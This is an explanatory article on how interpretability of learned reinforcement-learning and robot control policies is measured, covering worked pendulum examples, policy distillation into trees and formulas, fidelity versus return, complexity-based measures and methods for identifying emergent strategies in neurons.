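# Interpretability Metrics for Learned Reinforcement-Learning and Robot Control Policies

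## What is being measured when a controller is called interpretable?

A learned control policy, also called a controller, is a function that takes in what an agent or robot observes and returns what it does next. A training procedure adjusts the policy's parameters, usually the weights of a neural network, until it behaves well enough, so nobody has to write its rules by hand. The trained policy may balance a pole, play a video game or steer a car without anyone being able to state the rule it follows. Interpretability metrics are attempts to quantify how well people can understand such a policy.

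Researchers have proposed many interpretability metrics but have not settled on any. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers and lists the lack of a unified way to compare methods among the field's shortcomings. Of the 238 papers that fall squarely within the field, only 55 compare their explanations with those of another method, and only 55 include a user study. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) also finds inconsistent terminology across eleven surveys of metrics for explainable AI, with the same metric name given different definitions and the same property given different names. A claim that one controller is "more interpretable" than another therefore means little unless the reader knows what the researchers measured and what they counted as understanding.

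### The control loop on a pendulum

A pendulum is about the smallest example that has all the parts. A rod hangs from a motorised joint, and the controller has to swing it up and keep it there. The state, meaning the true condition of the world, consists of two numbers: the angle θ from upright, in radians, and the angular velocity ω. The policy itself receives an observation. In the version that the Farama Foundation documents for Gymnasium, a widely used collection of test environments, the observation is the cosine of the angle, its sine, and the angular velocity. The action is a single number, the torque u, between −2 and 2 newton metres. Each action earns a reward:

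r = −(θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001u²)

The reward at each step ranges from about −16.27 to 0, according to the reference page *Pendulum v1*, and is 0 when the rod stands upright and still with no torque applied. A rollout is one recorded run of the policy, and its return is the sum of its rewards, so a 100-step rollout has a return between about −1,627 and 0. Many definitions, including the one in Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also discount later rewards by multiplying the reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate one.

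One step can be worked by hand. A programming tutorial hosted by CoCalc gives the equation of motion. For a rod of length 1 metre and mass 1 kilogram, with gravity rounded to 10 and a time step of 0.05 seconds, it becomes:

new ω = ω + (15 sin θ + 3u) × 0.05

Suppose the rod is at rest at θ = 0.5, about 29 degrees from upright. The observation is (0.878, 0.479, 0), and the policy applies the strongest available push towards upright, u = −2. Gravity contributes 7.19 inside the bracket and the motor −6, so the new angular velocity is about +0.06, and the rod falls away from upright despite the full torque. The reward for the step is −0.254, and the next observation is (0.876, 0.482, 0.060). The policy and the rod form a closed loop because each action depends on the current observation and affects the next one.

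The motor can hold the rod only within about 24 degrees of vertical, where 15 sin θ is at most 6, so a steady push in one direction will never bring it from hanging to the top. A successful policy has to rock the rod back and forth to gather speed and then catch it near upright, although the reward formula contains no term for rocking. Rocking is an emergent strategy, meaning a regular way of acting that arises in training and that no designer specified or named.

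In this task the observation determines the state exactly, but often it does not. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) trained a lane-following policy on front-camera images but described its behaviour with two state variables, the car's heading error and its distance from the lane centre. They caution that state variables picked by people may be too limited to describe what a policy has learned.

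### Where the rules come from

In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, the environment gives rewards, and the algorithm changes the weights so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. Wang and colleagues trained their pendulum policies this way. Imitation learning fits the policy to recorded examples of competent behaviour, as an ordinary prediction problem, and needs no reward. Wang and colleagues used it to train their driving policy on roughly 200,000 pairs of images and control commands, minimising the squared difference between the network's commands and the recorded ones.

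In reinforcement learning the designer chooses a reward, and in imitation learning a set of examples, but nobody writes the mapping from observation to action. The examples record what the expert did but not why. A network that matches a human driver may therefore steer by the lane markings or by the car in front, if the two agreed in the data. Lipton (2016) notes more generally in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the associations a model learns from examples need not reflect causes.

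A high return shows only how well the policy did under the test conditions. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) traces the need for interpretability to this kind of incompleteness, because nobody can list every situation in which a system might fail at a complex task. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) includes among its planned test cases a data-centre cooling controller trained on summer weather and then deployed in winter. The controller's code has no bug, and its summer return does not show that it may fail in winter.

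### Policy, internal unit or explanation

Metrics in this field score three kinds of object. Some score the whole policy, for instance by counting the branches of a decision-tree policy. Others score internal units, for instance by measuring how much one neuron's response reveals about what the robot is currently doing. The rest score an explanation of the policy, such as a saliency map, which marks the pixels that mattered for an action.

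Researchers usually measure an explanation by its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the policy it describes. Cheng and colleagues describe the common test, which is to remove the inputs or moments that the explanation marks as critical and see how far the agent's performance falls. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes fidelity for explanations that are simpler copies of the policy as a distance between the copy and the original.

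A good score for one object does not imply a good score for another. A saliency map may mark the right pixels for a network whose calculations no person could follow. A short decision tree can be easy to read and still push the pendulum the wrong way in states where the original network pushes it the right way. Lipton similarly distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which can be useful without showing how the model works.

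### Simulatability and the three levels of evaluation

The notion of understanding that researchers on policies most often adopt is simulatability. In Lipton's strict sense, a model is transparent if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a policy that passes easily. It drives a car that is too weak to climb out of a valley directly. From the position x and velocity v it computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

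- push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
- no push: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

Near the bottom of the valley, at x = −0.5, with the car rolling left at v = −0.02, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the car pushes left. When the car rolls right at the same speed, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it pushes right. Anyone with a calculator can reproduce each action, but must try several states to see the strategy, which is to build up speed by pushing in the direction the car is already moving. Being able to simulate a policy step by step therefore doesn't guarantee understanding its strategy.

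Lipton also splits simulatability into the size of a model and the work needed to compute one output, because the two can differ greatly. A full decision tree ten levels deep has 1,024 leaves, but a person needs only ten comparisons to reach one. He concludes that no family of models is inherently interpretable, since a compact neural network may be easier to follow than a very deep tree. What counts as "reasonable time" remains a judgement. Kohler and colleagues measure a program's running time and size in place of using a human reader, which is convenient, but whether these measurements track human understanding is an empirical question.

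Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how closely they match actual use. Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on the real task. For example, engineers receive a failing controller with an explanation, and the experimenter checks whether they find the fault. Human-grounded evaluation also tests people, but on a simpler task. In forward simulation, participants see an explanation and an observation and predict the output, here the torque. In counterfactual simulation, they say what would have to change to produce a different output. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and scores a formal proxy, such as the number of branches in a tree.

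Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a proxy for interpretability most appropriate once human experiments have validated the kind of model that scores well on it. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning often skip that step. In Saulières's count, fewer than a quarter of the papers included a user study, and Qing and colleagues note that many papers support their claim to explainability by describing one or two examples.

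The choice of level reflects a disagreement about what understanding is. Rachum and colleagues interpret the use of satisfaction ratings as the view that people understand if enough of them feel that they do, and the use of simulatability tests as the view that understanding is the ability to predict. They instead propose having a language-model coding agent use each explanation method to repair a deliberately broken policy, and scoring the method by how well the repaired policy performs. The proposal has no results yet, and it doesn't fit neatly into any of the three levels because it would use a realistic task but no human participants.

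### Entropy, mutual information and intervention

Metrics for internal units are mostly based on two quantities from information theory. One is entropy, which measures, in bits, how uncertain one is about a variable before observing it. For outcomes with probabilities p, entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p. If a pendulum policy spends 50 of 100 time steps swinging the rod up and 50 balancing it, the entropy of the strategy is 1 bit. With 90 steps of balancing and 10 of swinging, it is only 0.47 bits, because guessing "balancing" would usually be right.

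Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty that a second variable removes. In the even split, if a neuron is high in all 50 swinging steps and low in all 50 balancing steps, its value identifies the strategy, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If it is high in 25 of each, the mutual information is 0. If it is high in 40 of the swinging steps and 10 of the balancing steps, guessing the strategy from its value is right 80 percent of the time, but the mutual information is only 0.28 bits. Real neurons take continuous values, so Wang and colleagues first sort the responses into bins. One of their metrics also divides the mutual information by the entropy of the strategy. Without this division, a rare strategy would always score low, because a neuron can carry at most 0.47 bits about a strategy whose entropy is 0.47 bits.

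Neither quantity shows that a neuron affects the policy's output. Suppose neurons A and B both equal 1 while the policy swings the rod and 0 while it balances, and the torque is 2A + 0B. Each neuron carries the full bit, but an intervention, a deliberate change to an input or an internal activation, reveals their different effects. Setting A to 0 during a swing reduces the torque from 2 to 0, while setting B to 0 leaves it unchanged. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) intervenes on inputs to estimate how strongly each region of a camera image influences a robot's action.

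### What sets control apart from image classification

Most methods for evaluating explanations were developed for models that label images or predict outcomes. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) observes that even recent evaluation frameworks mainly suit such static settings. In a closed loop, a controller's mistake affects its next input, whereas an image classifier's mistake has no effect on the next image it receives. Suppose the pendulum is at rest at θ = 0.4. The full torque of −2 returns the rod towards upright, because the motor's angular acceleration of −6 slightly outweighs gravity's 5.84. If a copy of the policy applies −1.9 instead, the rod falls, even though the copy is within 5 percent of the original on every action.

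Imitation learning shows the same effect at scale. Kohler and colleagues trained simple policies to copy neural networks. The copies did better when the network also supplied the right action for states they had reached themselves than when they learned only from states the network had visited. This is probably because small errors lead a copy into states it has no examples for.

Interventions have the same difficulty. A change that barely alters the next action may still ruin the task, so *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) calls for tracing an intervention's effect through later states and actions to final task success. It studies vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are large robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output motor actions. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) note in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* that checking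 an internal change requires resource-intensive closed-loop rollouts, and that the outputs are movements, which people can't read like words.

Behaviour also extends over time. Rocking a pendulum, for example, takes many steps, and no single torque reveals it. Most research still explains either single decisions or whole policies. Saulières counted 176 works that explain policies, 90 that explain individual actions, and only 13 that explain sequences of actions.

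The last difference is whether the factors to be separated are known in advance. Researchers who test whether the units of an image model separate object type from viewing angle can compare the units with known types and angles. Wang and colleagues point out that no list of a policy's strategies exists before training, so they had to build a substitute from the trained network itself.

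## Can the policy be rewritten in a form that people can follow?

If nobody can follow a neural network's calculations, one option is to train a simpler policy that acts the same way, which researchers call distillation. The original network is the teacher, and the student is something people have a better chance of following, such as a decision tree, a linear formula or a short program. A student meant to replace the teacher should be judged mainly by its own return, while one meant to explain the teacher must choose the actions the teacher would choose. A student can be good for one purpose and useless for the other, so many scores in this area are easy to misread.

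### From behaviour cloning to VIPER

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, in which a standard learning algorithm trains the student to imitate the teacher network, using the teacher's recorded states and actions. For decision trees, this algorithm is usually CART, which repeatedly splits the data at the threshold on a single variable that best separates the actions.

A cloned student has been trained only on states the teacher visited. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) bound the resulting harm in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If a task lasts T steps, each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the student picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the states the teacher visits, the student's total penalty can exceed the teacher's by as much as T²ε. The bound grows with T² because the first mistake can happen at any of T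 steps and may lead the student into unfamiliar states, where it errs for up to T more steps. With T = 200 and ε = 0.001, a student would make 0.2 mistakes on average along the teacher's path, but the bound allows an extra penalty of 40.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which works in rounds:

1. Run the teacher, record its states and actions, and fit a first student.
2. Run the student and record the states it reaches, including those its own mistakes lead to.
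3. Look up the action the teacher would have taken in each of these states, and add the pairs to the dataset.
4. Fit a new student to everything collected so far and return to step 2. After the last round, keep the student that does best in validation.

The extra cost is now at most about uTε, where ε is the error rate on the states that the students visit and u is the largest extra cost that one wrong action causes if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can recover from a wrong action within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. But when one wrong action ends the task, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning.

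Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, designed VIPER with such critical states in mind. It needs the teacher's Q-function, Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and letting the teacher act from then on. Each state gets a weight:

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the expected return if the teacher also chooses the current action, so the weight is the return lost by taking the worst available action. Suppose a pole is about to fall, and the right push leads to 100 more points while the wrong one leads to 5. The weight is 95. If the pole is upright and almost still, the wrong push may lose only one point, for a weight of 1. VIPER follows the rounds of DAgger but resamples the data in proportion to these weights before it fits each tree. The falling pole then counts 95 times as much as the steady one,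 so the tree uses its branches on states where a mistake loses many points.

VIPER produced much smaller trees than DAgger when Bastani and colleagues distilled a network that plays the Atari game Pong. The trees took the positions and motion of the ball and paddle as inputs. VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score of 21, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, they needed 127 and 3,459. VIPER's trees are still larger than necessary for the return they earn, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). Even with better copying, the distilled tree performs poorly if no tree approximates the teacher well, as *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out.

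### Fidelity and the gap in return

The usual measure of a copy is action agreement, the share of states in which student and teacher choose the same action:

fidelity = (number of states where the actions match) / (number of states tested)

The other obvious measure is the gap in return, which is the teacher's average return minus the student's. A student with high fidelity can still have a large gap, because small error rates add up over a rollout. A student that agrees with its teacher on 98 percent of steps will disagree on an average of four steps in a 200-step rollout. If the errors are independent, the chance of no disagreements is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2 percent. Raising that chance to 90 percent would require agreement on about 99.95 percent of steps.

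In a closed loop, errors are rarely independent, and not every disagreement matters. Bastani and colleagues made up a task that shows how far fidelity and return can diverge. In one version, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with 99 cells on each side. A reward of 300 lies behind a side exit one cell before the left end, and a reward slightly less than 300 lies at the right end. The teacher walks left and takes the exit.

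A student that always walks left matches the teacher on 99 of its 100 moves, but it misses the exit and earns nothing. A student that always walks right earns almost the full reward, though it matches on only 1 move of 100 because the teacher would have turned back at every cell but the last. VIPER's weighted loss correctly ranks the second student higher as a replacement for the teacher, even though that student would be a very poor explanation of the teacher's behavior.

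Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, a distillation framework, met a milder form of this in practice. They distilled trained networks into decision trees, linear regressions and logistic regressions, which compute one linear score per action. One of their tasks was LunarLander, in which a craft must land softly by firing its engines. For a network trained with the DQN algorithm, the results were:

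| Student | Fidelity | Return, as a share of the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the primary measure and fidelity a secondary diagnostic. That is reasonable for replacing the network, but when the aim is to understand it, a student that earns nearly twice its teacher's return is a warning sign. The student must be doing something the teacher doesn't, so its formula can't explain why the teacher lands so badly.

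In both Atari games that Qian and colleagues tested, the network trained with the A2C algorithm took the same action throughout, so a tree with a single leaf copied it perfectly. They rightly describe these trivial successes as uninformative.

Scores can be much lower when the explanation is a summary. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) explains an agent with a graph whose nodes are clusters of similar states and whose edges are actions. The agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Over a run of about 2,000 steps, its action matched the graph's prediction 63.4 percent of the time in normal operation. This fell to 42.8 percent when an attack with a rate of 50 percent forced harmful actions on the agent in risky states. Both figures are averages over five graphs.

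For three agents trained or patched to be safer, the match was between 31.7 and 34.25 percent. Shefin and colleagues treat a match of 63.4 percent as evidence that the graph captures the agent's behaviour well. But if errors were independent, a graph with that score would predict ten actions in a row correctly only about 1 percent of the time. The graph may show the agent's general route, but it predicts single actions poorly, especially for the agents with safety measures.

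These percentages mean little without a baseline for how often different policies agree anyway. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) measured this in MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which units gather resources, build and fight. A policy picked at random from the same collection agreed with the original on 73.3 percent of actions, and one written for a different map agreed on 56.4 percent. Much of the game consists of workers gathering resources, so policies with quite different strategies still share most of their actions. A fidelity of 73 percent in MicroRTS would therefore be no better than that of a randomly picked policy. Judging the same score in LunarLander requires knowing how often an unrelated policy would match the original there.

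### Which states the average covers

Fidelity is an average over a chosen set of states. Qian and colleagues use the states the original policy visits, while DAgger aims for low error on the states the student visits. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) defines fidelity more generally as the distance between a function and its approximation over a region of interest. This definition also covers continuous actions but does not specify the region.

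In the pendulum task, a student's fidelity can depend heavily on whether it is measured on the teacher's states or the student's own. Suppose the teacher spends 15 steps swinging the rod up and 185 steps balancing it. A student that copies every balancing action but gets every swinging action wrong has 92.5 percent fidelity on the teacher's states. When that student controls the pendulum, it never gets the rod up, so all 200 of its states are swinging states and its fidelity on them is zero.

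Fidelity averaged over the teacher's states measures how well the student describes what the teacher normally does, while the average over the student's own states shows whether it would stay on course as a replacement. Neither average gives much weight to rare emergencies, and VIPER's weights correct for this. Reporting fidelity on both sets of states, along with the return, would make the failed swing-up obvious.

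### Counting the work of reading

A faithful copy helps only if people can follow it. The most common measure is the number of nodes or leaves in a tree. This count doesn't separate the size of a model from the work of computing one output, as Lipton does, and it can't be used to compare a tree with a formula. Kohler and colleagues instead use two proxies that apply to any policy. Running time is a proxy for the work of computing one action by hand, and size in bytes is a proxy for the work of reading the whole policy.

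To test these proxies, they distilled roughly 40,000 policies from published expert networks: about 35,000 for classic control tasks such as the pendulum, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. The distilled policies were linear policies, decision trees, small neural networks and oblique trees, whose branches test a weighted sum of variables instead of a single variable.

Kohler and colleagues "unfolded" each policy before measuring it, rewriting it in plain Python that performs one operation after another, with no library calls or array operations. Without this step, policies of the same type got nearly the same scores whether they had few parameters or many, because a call such as "predict" looks the same and runs about equally fast in either case.

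The linear policy given earlier for the car in the valley shows what the unfolded measures capture. Computing each of its three scores takes two multiplications and two additions, counting a subtraction as an addition, and finding the highest takes two comparisons. Every action therefore requires 6 multiplications, 6 additions and 2 comparisons, or 14 operations in total. A full decision tree of depth 3 contains 7 tests but uses only 3 of them to choose any one action.

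| Policy | Operations for one action | Operations to read in full |
|---|---|---|
| Linear policy | 14 | 14 |
| Tree of depth 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Tree of depth 4 | 4 | 15 |
| Tree of depth 10 | 10 | 1,023 |

The tree requires less work per action at every depth shown, but from depth 4 onwards there is more of it to read. Kohler and colleagues found the same pattern: trees were faster than neural networks, but a network could be smaller than a tree with a similar number of parameters. They point out that the ranking by time fits earlier user studies in which people found trees easier to understand than equations. However, those studies concerned classifiers, and participants did not have to follow a controller over many steps.

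Both proxies treat the reader as a kind of processor. A computer multiplies by 30.830 about as fast as it compares two numbers, but a person doesn't, so running time probably understates the advantage of trees. The proxies also depend on how someone writes the policy down. Subtracting the car's push-right score from its push-left score gives a single test:

push left rather than right if 1.732x − 39.067v + 0.521 > 0

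At x = −0.5, near the bottom of the valley, this means pushing left whenever the velocity is below about −0.009. The test uses 5 operations and always makes the same choice between left and right as the original scores. It also makes the strategy of pushing in the direction of travel much easier to see. A policy's size in bytes depends on how the policy is written, and there may be a clearer way to write it.

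Leaf counts have a similar weakness, because a tree can lose leaves without any change in its decisions. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, use the number of leaves because they consider it independent of syntax, but one of their clean-up steps lowers that number by merging neighbouring leaves that choose the same action.

Sometimes the policy shown in a paper differs from the one that was scored. Qian and colleagues draw their trees cut to a depth of three so that people can read them, but they compute fidelity and return for the full trees. Nobody has reported the fidelity of the trees that readers see.

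### Does readability cost return?

The evidence doesn't support a general rule that readable policies perform worse. In Kohler and colleagues' comparison, the type of policy with the best trade-off between readability and performance varied by task. It was a small neural network in LunarLander and a tree in Pong. In LunarLander, policies could be made simpler up to a point without losing return. In Pong, policies had to be simple to some degree to solve the game, perhaps because simplicity prevents overfitting.

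Other results depend on what return counts as success. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, Kohler and colleagues set the threshold at 3,000 and report that some relatively simple policies reach it. Ringer and Tokic limited their trees to 1,024 leaves and obtained a return of 5,023, which passes that threshold but is only 56 percent of their teacher's 8,898. They attribute the shortfall to the limit on leaves. Bastani and colleagues came within 5 percent of a weaker teacher, with a return of 4,014 against 4,189, but their tree had 9,757 nodes, far too many for anyone to read.

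The number of input variables seems to matter a lot. Kohler and colleagues trained a model to predict from a task's properties how simple a good policy for it would be. The number of state variables accounted for 81 percent of the predictive importance for running time and 36 percent for size. Pong, with 20 variables, had readable solutions, but in Seaquest, a submarine game with 180, none of their student policies reached the required score. They take this as support for the view that interpretable policies are hard to find for high-dimensional tasks. However, the students were small, with at most 128 tree nodes or two layers of 16 units, and the Atari games had few training runs. The result doesn't rule out that a somewhat larger policy could reach the score and still be readable with effort.

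Ringer and Tokic approached the trade-off from the opposite direction, starting with large trees and pruning them. Their most successful method counts how often the policy visits each node, removes the least visited nodes, and runs the policy again. If the return has fallen too far, it restores the nodes and tries removing fewer. This check is necessary because some rarely visited nodes are crucial, which is the same problem of critical states that VIPER addresses.

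Returns usually fell as trees shrank, with a sharp drop below some size, but not always steadily. In a version of LunarLander with continuous actions, the tree kept 90 percent of the teacher's return at 1,024 leaves, about 52 percent at 116 and 78 percent at 32. The standard deviations across rollouts were around 100 points on returns of 140 to 240, so the higher return at 32 leaves than at 116 may partly be noise. Still, the results give little reason to prefer the tree with 116 leaves to the one with 32.

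### The cost of answering questions about a policy

Another approach measures how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about a policy. Engineers may want to know, for instance, whether a lander ever fires downwards when it is close to the ground. If a program can answer such questions quickly, the policy is in one sense easier to understand.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a definition. One class of models is more interpretable than another for a given question if the question is computationally easier to answer in the worst case. The paper covers models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, which could represent a controller that either brakes or doesn't. The table shows the results for three questions. "Fast" means that the time needed to answer grows only polynomially with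 the size of the model.

| Question | Decision diagrams, including trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs reverse the output? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Are k inputs enough to fix the output, whatever the others are? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the rest give "yes"? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

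No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still, and #P-complete problems are the counting counterparts of NP-complete ones. Trees are in an easier class than neural networks for all three questions, which supports the common belief that trees are easier to interpret. Neither trees nor linear models are easier for every question. A linear controller makes it easy to find the few readings that determine an action, while a tree makes it easy to compute how often the controller brakes.

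These are worst-case results about whole classes of models, so a particular small network may be easier to analyse than a particular large tree. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their notion of interpretability is the right one. The advantage of simple models can also disappear when a question concerns only realistic inputs. *Hard to Explain* (2024) shows that if a neural network decides which inputs count as realistic, the difficulty of answering comes mainly from that network's complexity, even when the model under study is a tree. The same may apply to controllers, where the useful questions concern states that the robot can reach.

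The 769-node tree also had the shortest measured analysis times. Bastani and colleagues computed how far the inputs of a Pong policy could change before its action changed, which took under 3 seconds per state for this tree. For a neural network, a different program took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Kohler and colleagues object that times from different programs aren't comparable. The times for the two trees are more comparable because both trees went through the same procedure. The tree from DAgger, about ten times larger, took 36 to 40 seconds.

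Kohler and colleagues ran their own test only on neural networks. For each task, they generated 500 random questions about whether any state in some range leads to an action in some range, and timed the verification when the answer was no. Verification time rose steeply with the networks' running time and size, which they consider a validation of their proxies. But a larger network naturally takes longer to run and verify and more space to store, so the result is little evidence of whether the proxies rank trees and networks correctly against each other.

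Verification can be useful even when it doesn't measure human understanding. Bastani and colleagues distilled a network for a simplified Pong into a 31-node tree that played perfectly in 50 test rollouts. The verifier still found a losing case, in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle oscillates and misses it. They used this case to find the region where the tree chose badly, and added one node at the top to correct it. They then proved that the repaired controller never loses.

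The original network did not have this flaw, but it is not known whether it has others. The proof applies only to the tree, so it helps an engineer who deploys the tree but not one who keeps the network and uses the tree to explain it.

### A language model as the reader

Bashir and colleagues try to approximate a human reader more closely without recruiting people. One language model receives a policy written as a program and explains it in everyday language, without going through the code line by line or using programming jargon. A second model checks for jargon, and a third tries to rebuild the program from the explanation alone. The score measures how closely the best of five reconstructions matches the original program's behaviour. They reason that a program must be understandable if a plain description is enough to recover its behaviour.

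To test the score, they made programs deliberately harder to read. All ten ordinary C programs, which did things such as sorting a list or computing square roots, scored 1.0. Versions from a contest for unreadable code scored 0. For 20 machine-written MicroRTS policies, Bashir and colleagues added lines that have no effect on behaviour:

| | Original | 10 useless lines | 23 useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
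| Same action | 94.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Same match result | 84.0% | 70.5% | 49.0% |

The scores fell as expected. With 23 useless lines, the reconstructions agreed with the originals no more often than a policy chosen at random from the same collection did (73.3 percent of actions), so the explanation had conveyed almost nothing specific about the policy.

The test shows that the score responds to clutter, which is only one source of difficulty. The easy programs were also textbook exercises, and a language model can rebuild a sorting program from little more than the word "sort". Bashir and colleagues warn that a model may know more about strategy games than the people who are meant to learn from the policy. They used GPT-4, and a stronger model might ignore the useless lines, which would raise the score without making the program easier for a person. Bashir and colleagues still regard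 user studies as the gold standard.

### Short rules over obscure variables

Bashir and colleagues remark that a neural network is a program too, in a language whose instructions add layers and nodes, so writing a policy as a program guarantees nothing. The same is true of writing it as a short tree. Compare two paths that Qian and colleagues print. The first is from LunarLander:

- vertical velocity at most −0.05: yes
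- angular velocity at most 0.02: yes
- vertical velocity at most −0.1: yes, so fire the main engine

The second is from the game Ms. Pac-Man:

- F13 at most 0.81: no
- F7 at most 1.97: yes
- F11 at most 20.08: yes, so take action 7

Each path has three tests, so counts of nodes, operations or bytes hardly distinguish them. The lander's rule makes sense to anyone who knows that the craft is falling. The Ms. Pac-Man rule means nothing to a reader, because F13, F7 and F11 are among the 16 numbers into which a neural network compresses the screen, and nobody knows what they represent. Qian and colleagues had a language model put the rule into words, and its explanation was that the agent took action 7 because F13 was above its threshold and F7 and F11 were below theirs. They list this missing meaning as a limitation of their method.

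The difficulty has moved from the tree into the network that supplies its inputs, and a measure that starts at the tree leaves that network out. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, whose method *ReShap* extends, avoided the problem by choosing tasks with named variables. For a cart that balances a pole, they reduced one network to a single line, with x and ẋ for the cart's position and velocity and θ and θ̇ for the pole's angle and angular velocity:

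−0.5x − 0.687ẋ − 1.09θ − θ̇ − 0.018 = 0

The policy pushes the cart in opposite directions on either side of this boundary. All four variables enter with the same sign, so when the cart is right of centre and moving right, and its pole is leaning and falling to the right, all four contribute to the same push.

The favourable Atari results of Bastani and colleagues and of Kohler and colleagues both depend on giving the students the positions of objects instead of pixels. A robot that works from camera images needs a component to extract those positions, and that component's errors become part of the policy.

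Ringer and Tokic accept that a larger tree may be easier to read than a smaller one if its variables are clearer, and doubt that leaf count is a sufficient measure. They call for user studies to find out which of these measures correspond to human understanding.

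## How can strategies that nobody specified be measured?

A short rule is little use if nobody knows what its variables mean, as with the compressed numbers in the Ms. Pac-Man tree. The same problem arises for every neuron in a policy, because its activity may not correspond to anything people can recognise. Researchers who study image models approach this problem by measuring disentanglement, the degree to which separate units encode separate factors of variation. A factor of variation is one underlying quantity, such as an object's colour or the camera angle.

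These measurements require a list of factors and the value of each factor in every example. For instance, *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) computes its scores on a dataset built from four known factors. A trained policy comes with no such list, and a recorded rollout doesn't label the steps at which the pendulum policy is rocking the rod.

### Five obstacles

Strategies are hard to measure because they lack names and labels, and also because they overlap. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves forward at high speed and at low speed. A neuron that responds in both cases may represent a mix of two strategies, or it may just respond to forward movement. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) argues that, in neural networks generally, being able to find and manipulate a concept doesn't show that the concept is independent of others.

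Strategies also unfold over time, as rocking does. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, argue that an action's meaning in walking depends on what comes before and after it.

Several neurons may encode a strategy jointly. Suppose the pendulum policy swings the rod when exactly one of neurons A and B is on, and balances it otherwise. If all four on/off combinations are equally common, neither neuron alone carries any information about the strategy, but together they carry the full bit needed to identify it. Wang and colleagues warn that such entanglement can make behaviour hard to identify even in a network with few neurons.

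People may also have no word for what the policy does. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that humans and machines have different concepts and that people will need to coin new words for the machines' ones. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) examines AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers extracted concepts from its network that were new compared with human games, and four leading grandmasters studied examples of them. All four then performed better than before. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people can learn an unnamed strategy from examples.

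### Building factors from the neurons

Wang and colleagues build their substitute for the missing list in five steps:

1. Run the trained policy and record the true state and every neuron's response, meaning its output value, at each time step.
2. For each neuron, fit a decision tree that predicts the response from the state.
3. Read each path from the tree's root to a leaf as a rule, joining the conditions along it with "and".
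4. Train a classifier that receives only the neuron's response and predicts which path the state followed. This allows people to interpret a deployed robot whose true state they don't know.
5. Pool the paths from all neurons and treat each path as one factor of variation.

Unlike a distilled tree, these trees predict a neuron's response and not the policy's action. One of the pendulum policies is a neural circuit policy (NCP), a small and sparsely connected type of network, and Wang and colleagues examined a layer of four neurons in it. The tree for one neuron has five paths:

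| Path | Angular velocity ω | Angle θ | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most −0.33 | any | turning in the negative direction |
| 2 | −0.33 to 0.44 | any | nearly still |
| 3 | above 0.44 | at most −1.31 | turning in the positive direction, low on one side |
| 4 | above 0.44 | −1.31 to 1.44 | turning in the positive direction, in the upper half |
| 5 | above 0.44 | above 1.44 | turning in the positive direction, low on the other side |

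A rod at θ = 0.5 with ω = 0.6 follows path 4. Wang and colleagues interpret the last three paths as separate strategies, two for swinging the rod from below and one for steadying it near the top.

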